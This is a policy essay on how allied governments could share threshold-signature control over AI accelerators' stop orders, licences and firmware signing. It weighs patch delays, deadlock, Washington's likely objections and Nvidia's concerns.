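A key split among several countries could still be exposed to one country's legal demands. If Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all kept their shares with American cloud companies, a US court order or secret demand might reach all three. With its own share, the US government would then have four, when a 3-of-5 rule requires only three. To prevent this, each government would have to keep its share on its own equipment and under its own law. The scheme could also let holders replace their shares regularly, so that an old stolen share wouldn't work with new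 ones.

Sharing control of the keys would not stop Washington from threatening a key holder with tariffs, sanctions on the officials responsible or delays to its next order of chips. But Washington would have to pressure several governments, and at least one of them would probably tell the target. That alone would make a quiet cut-off much harder than withholding a licence, which Washington can do on its own.

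Security patches create a conflict between speed and scrutiny. If the five governments needed 2, 4, 7, 12 and 30 days to review a patch for a serious flaw, a 3-of-5 rule would release it on day 7 and a 5-of-5 rule on day 30. Hackers could use the flaw throughout the delay, and the patch itself might help them find it.

An emergency procedure could let Nvidia release a patch with its signature alone, but Nvidia could then release any restriction as an emergency patch. Allies could accept the procedure more safely if owners could refuse the patch, and if the chip let them return to the last jointly approved version within, say, 90 days. That would require an exception to the chip's normal protection against old firmware, and anyone who could persuade an administrator to go back could then exploit the flaw that the patch had fixed.

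Deadlock is less dangerous if the chips keep running. If the key holders disagree about a stop order, nothing happens. Licences would need a default for when the holders disagree. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, proposes that a chip that misses a compliance check should lose some capabilities instead of shutting down immediately. Gomes also wants regional bodies, such as the African Union or ASEAN, to run their own verification authorities, so that rich countries don't make all the decisions.

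EU foreign-policy decisions usually need unanimity, so if member states treated signing as foreign policy, any one of them could block the EU's signature. Under a 5-of-5 rule, where all five keyholders must sign licence renewals, Malta could then stop accelerators in Japan. The EU could avoid this by giving a technical agency a standing instruction to renew licences unless the member states voted to refuse.

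### Which keys allies would have to share

Sharing one key would not be enough if another key could undo its effect. The table gives the rules that would best protect an ally that hosts the chips.

| Power | Rule that would protect the host | What could happen if one holder kept it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Order a chip to stop | Several signatures, always including the host's | That holder could disable the host's chips at once |
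| Renew operating licences | Any one holder, or the host alone | That holder could stop the chips by doing nothing |
| Sign firmware | Nvidia and several governments, including the host | That holder could rewrite every other rule |
| Change the list of holders or the number needed | All holders | That holder could remove the others |
| Revoke a chip's certificate | Several signatures, with published reasons | That holder could make the chip fail attestation |

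Sharing the keys would achieve little without joint control of firmware and of changes to the list of key holders. Certificate revocation matters less today, because a chip that fails attestation still runs. But revocation would become another way to disable chips if the key holders refused to license those without valid certificates.

If the chips had no operating licences and no stop command, allies would need to share only firmware approval, mainly so that no one could add those features later. That might be much easier than having five governments renew licences for hundreds of thousands of chips every month.

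### Why Washington might refuse

The US government hasn't publicly offered to share such keys, so its likely objections are inferences too. It would have good reason to worry about enforcement. If any one of five governments could renew a licence, a smuggler would need to bribe or deceive only one of them. CSIS found that American allies often lack equivalents to some of the most powerful US export-control tools, including the list that restricts sales to named foreign companies. An ally might therefore want to refuse a smuggler but lack the legal authority to do so.

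Secrecy would also cause difficulties, because the evidence against a buyer might come from an American spy or an intercepted message. To get three signatures, US officials would have to either show at least some of the evidence to allied governments, any of which Chinese intelligence might have penetrated, or ask them to sign without seeing it. Signatures given without seeing the evidence would be nearly worthless as a check.

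Washington might also want to keep the power as leverage. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the designers of the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule created a framework for using AI exports to influence countries not firmly aligned with the United States. Those governments would adopt American technology standards and protections in exchange for chips. An official who thinks this way would see a jointly held key as giving up some of the leverage that the chips provide.

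In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, including those meant for allied forces to use in a war, and the United States kept the codes. This suggests how the US government behaves when it worries about allied custody. American security officials would probably find the comparison with accelerators natural, though it is imperfect because accelerators are commercial products that allies have bought.

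Nvidia would object too. Foreign officials would need access to some of its most valuable code to approve firmware properly, and several of their countries have companies that compete with Nvidia. Nvidia would also remain responsible to customers for flaws even when it had written a fix but couldn't yet release it.

But the US would benefit from sharing control. Gomes argues that leading AI nations have an interest in common verification hardware because the alternative is a patchwork of national rules, and that chipmakers would gain access to more markets. Allies that shared control might also accept closer tracking, and they would have more reason to investigate chip diversions in their own countries. If the US only wants to stop smuggling to China, it loses little by letting Japan veto the shut-off of chips in Osaka.

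The holders could give the United States more weight without giving it sole control. Suppose it held two shares, each of the other four holders had one, and a stop order needed four of the six. The United States could act with any two allies, and any three allies could block it. The holders could also let the United States suspend a suspected stolen chip on its own for 72 hours, after which the chip would restart unless enough other holders had signed. The host would need a firm limit on repeat suspensions, since otherwise the United States could keep a chip off indefinitely by renewing the suspension.
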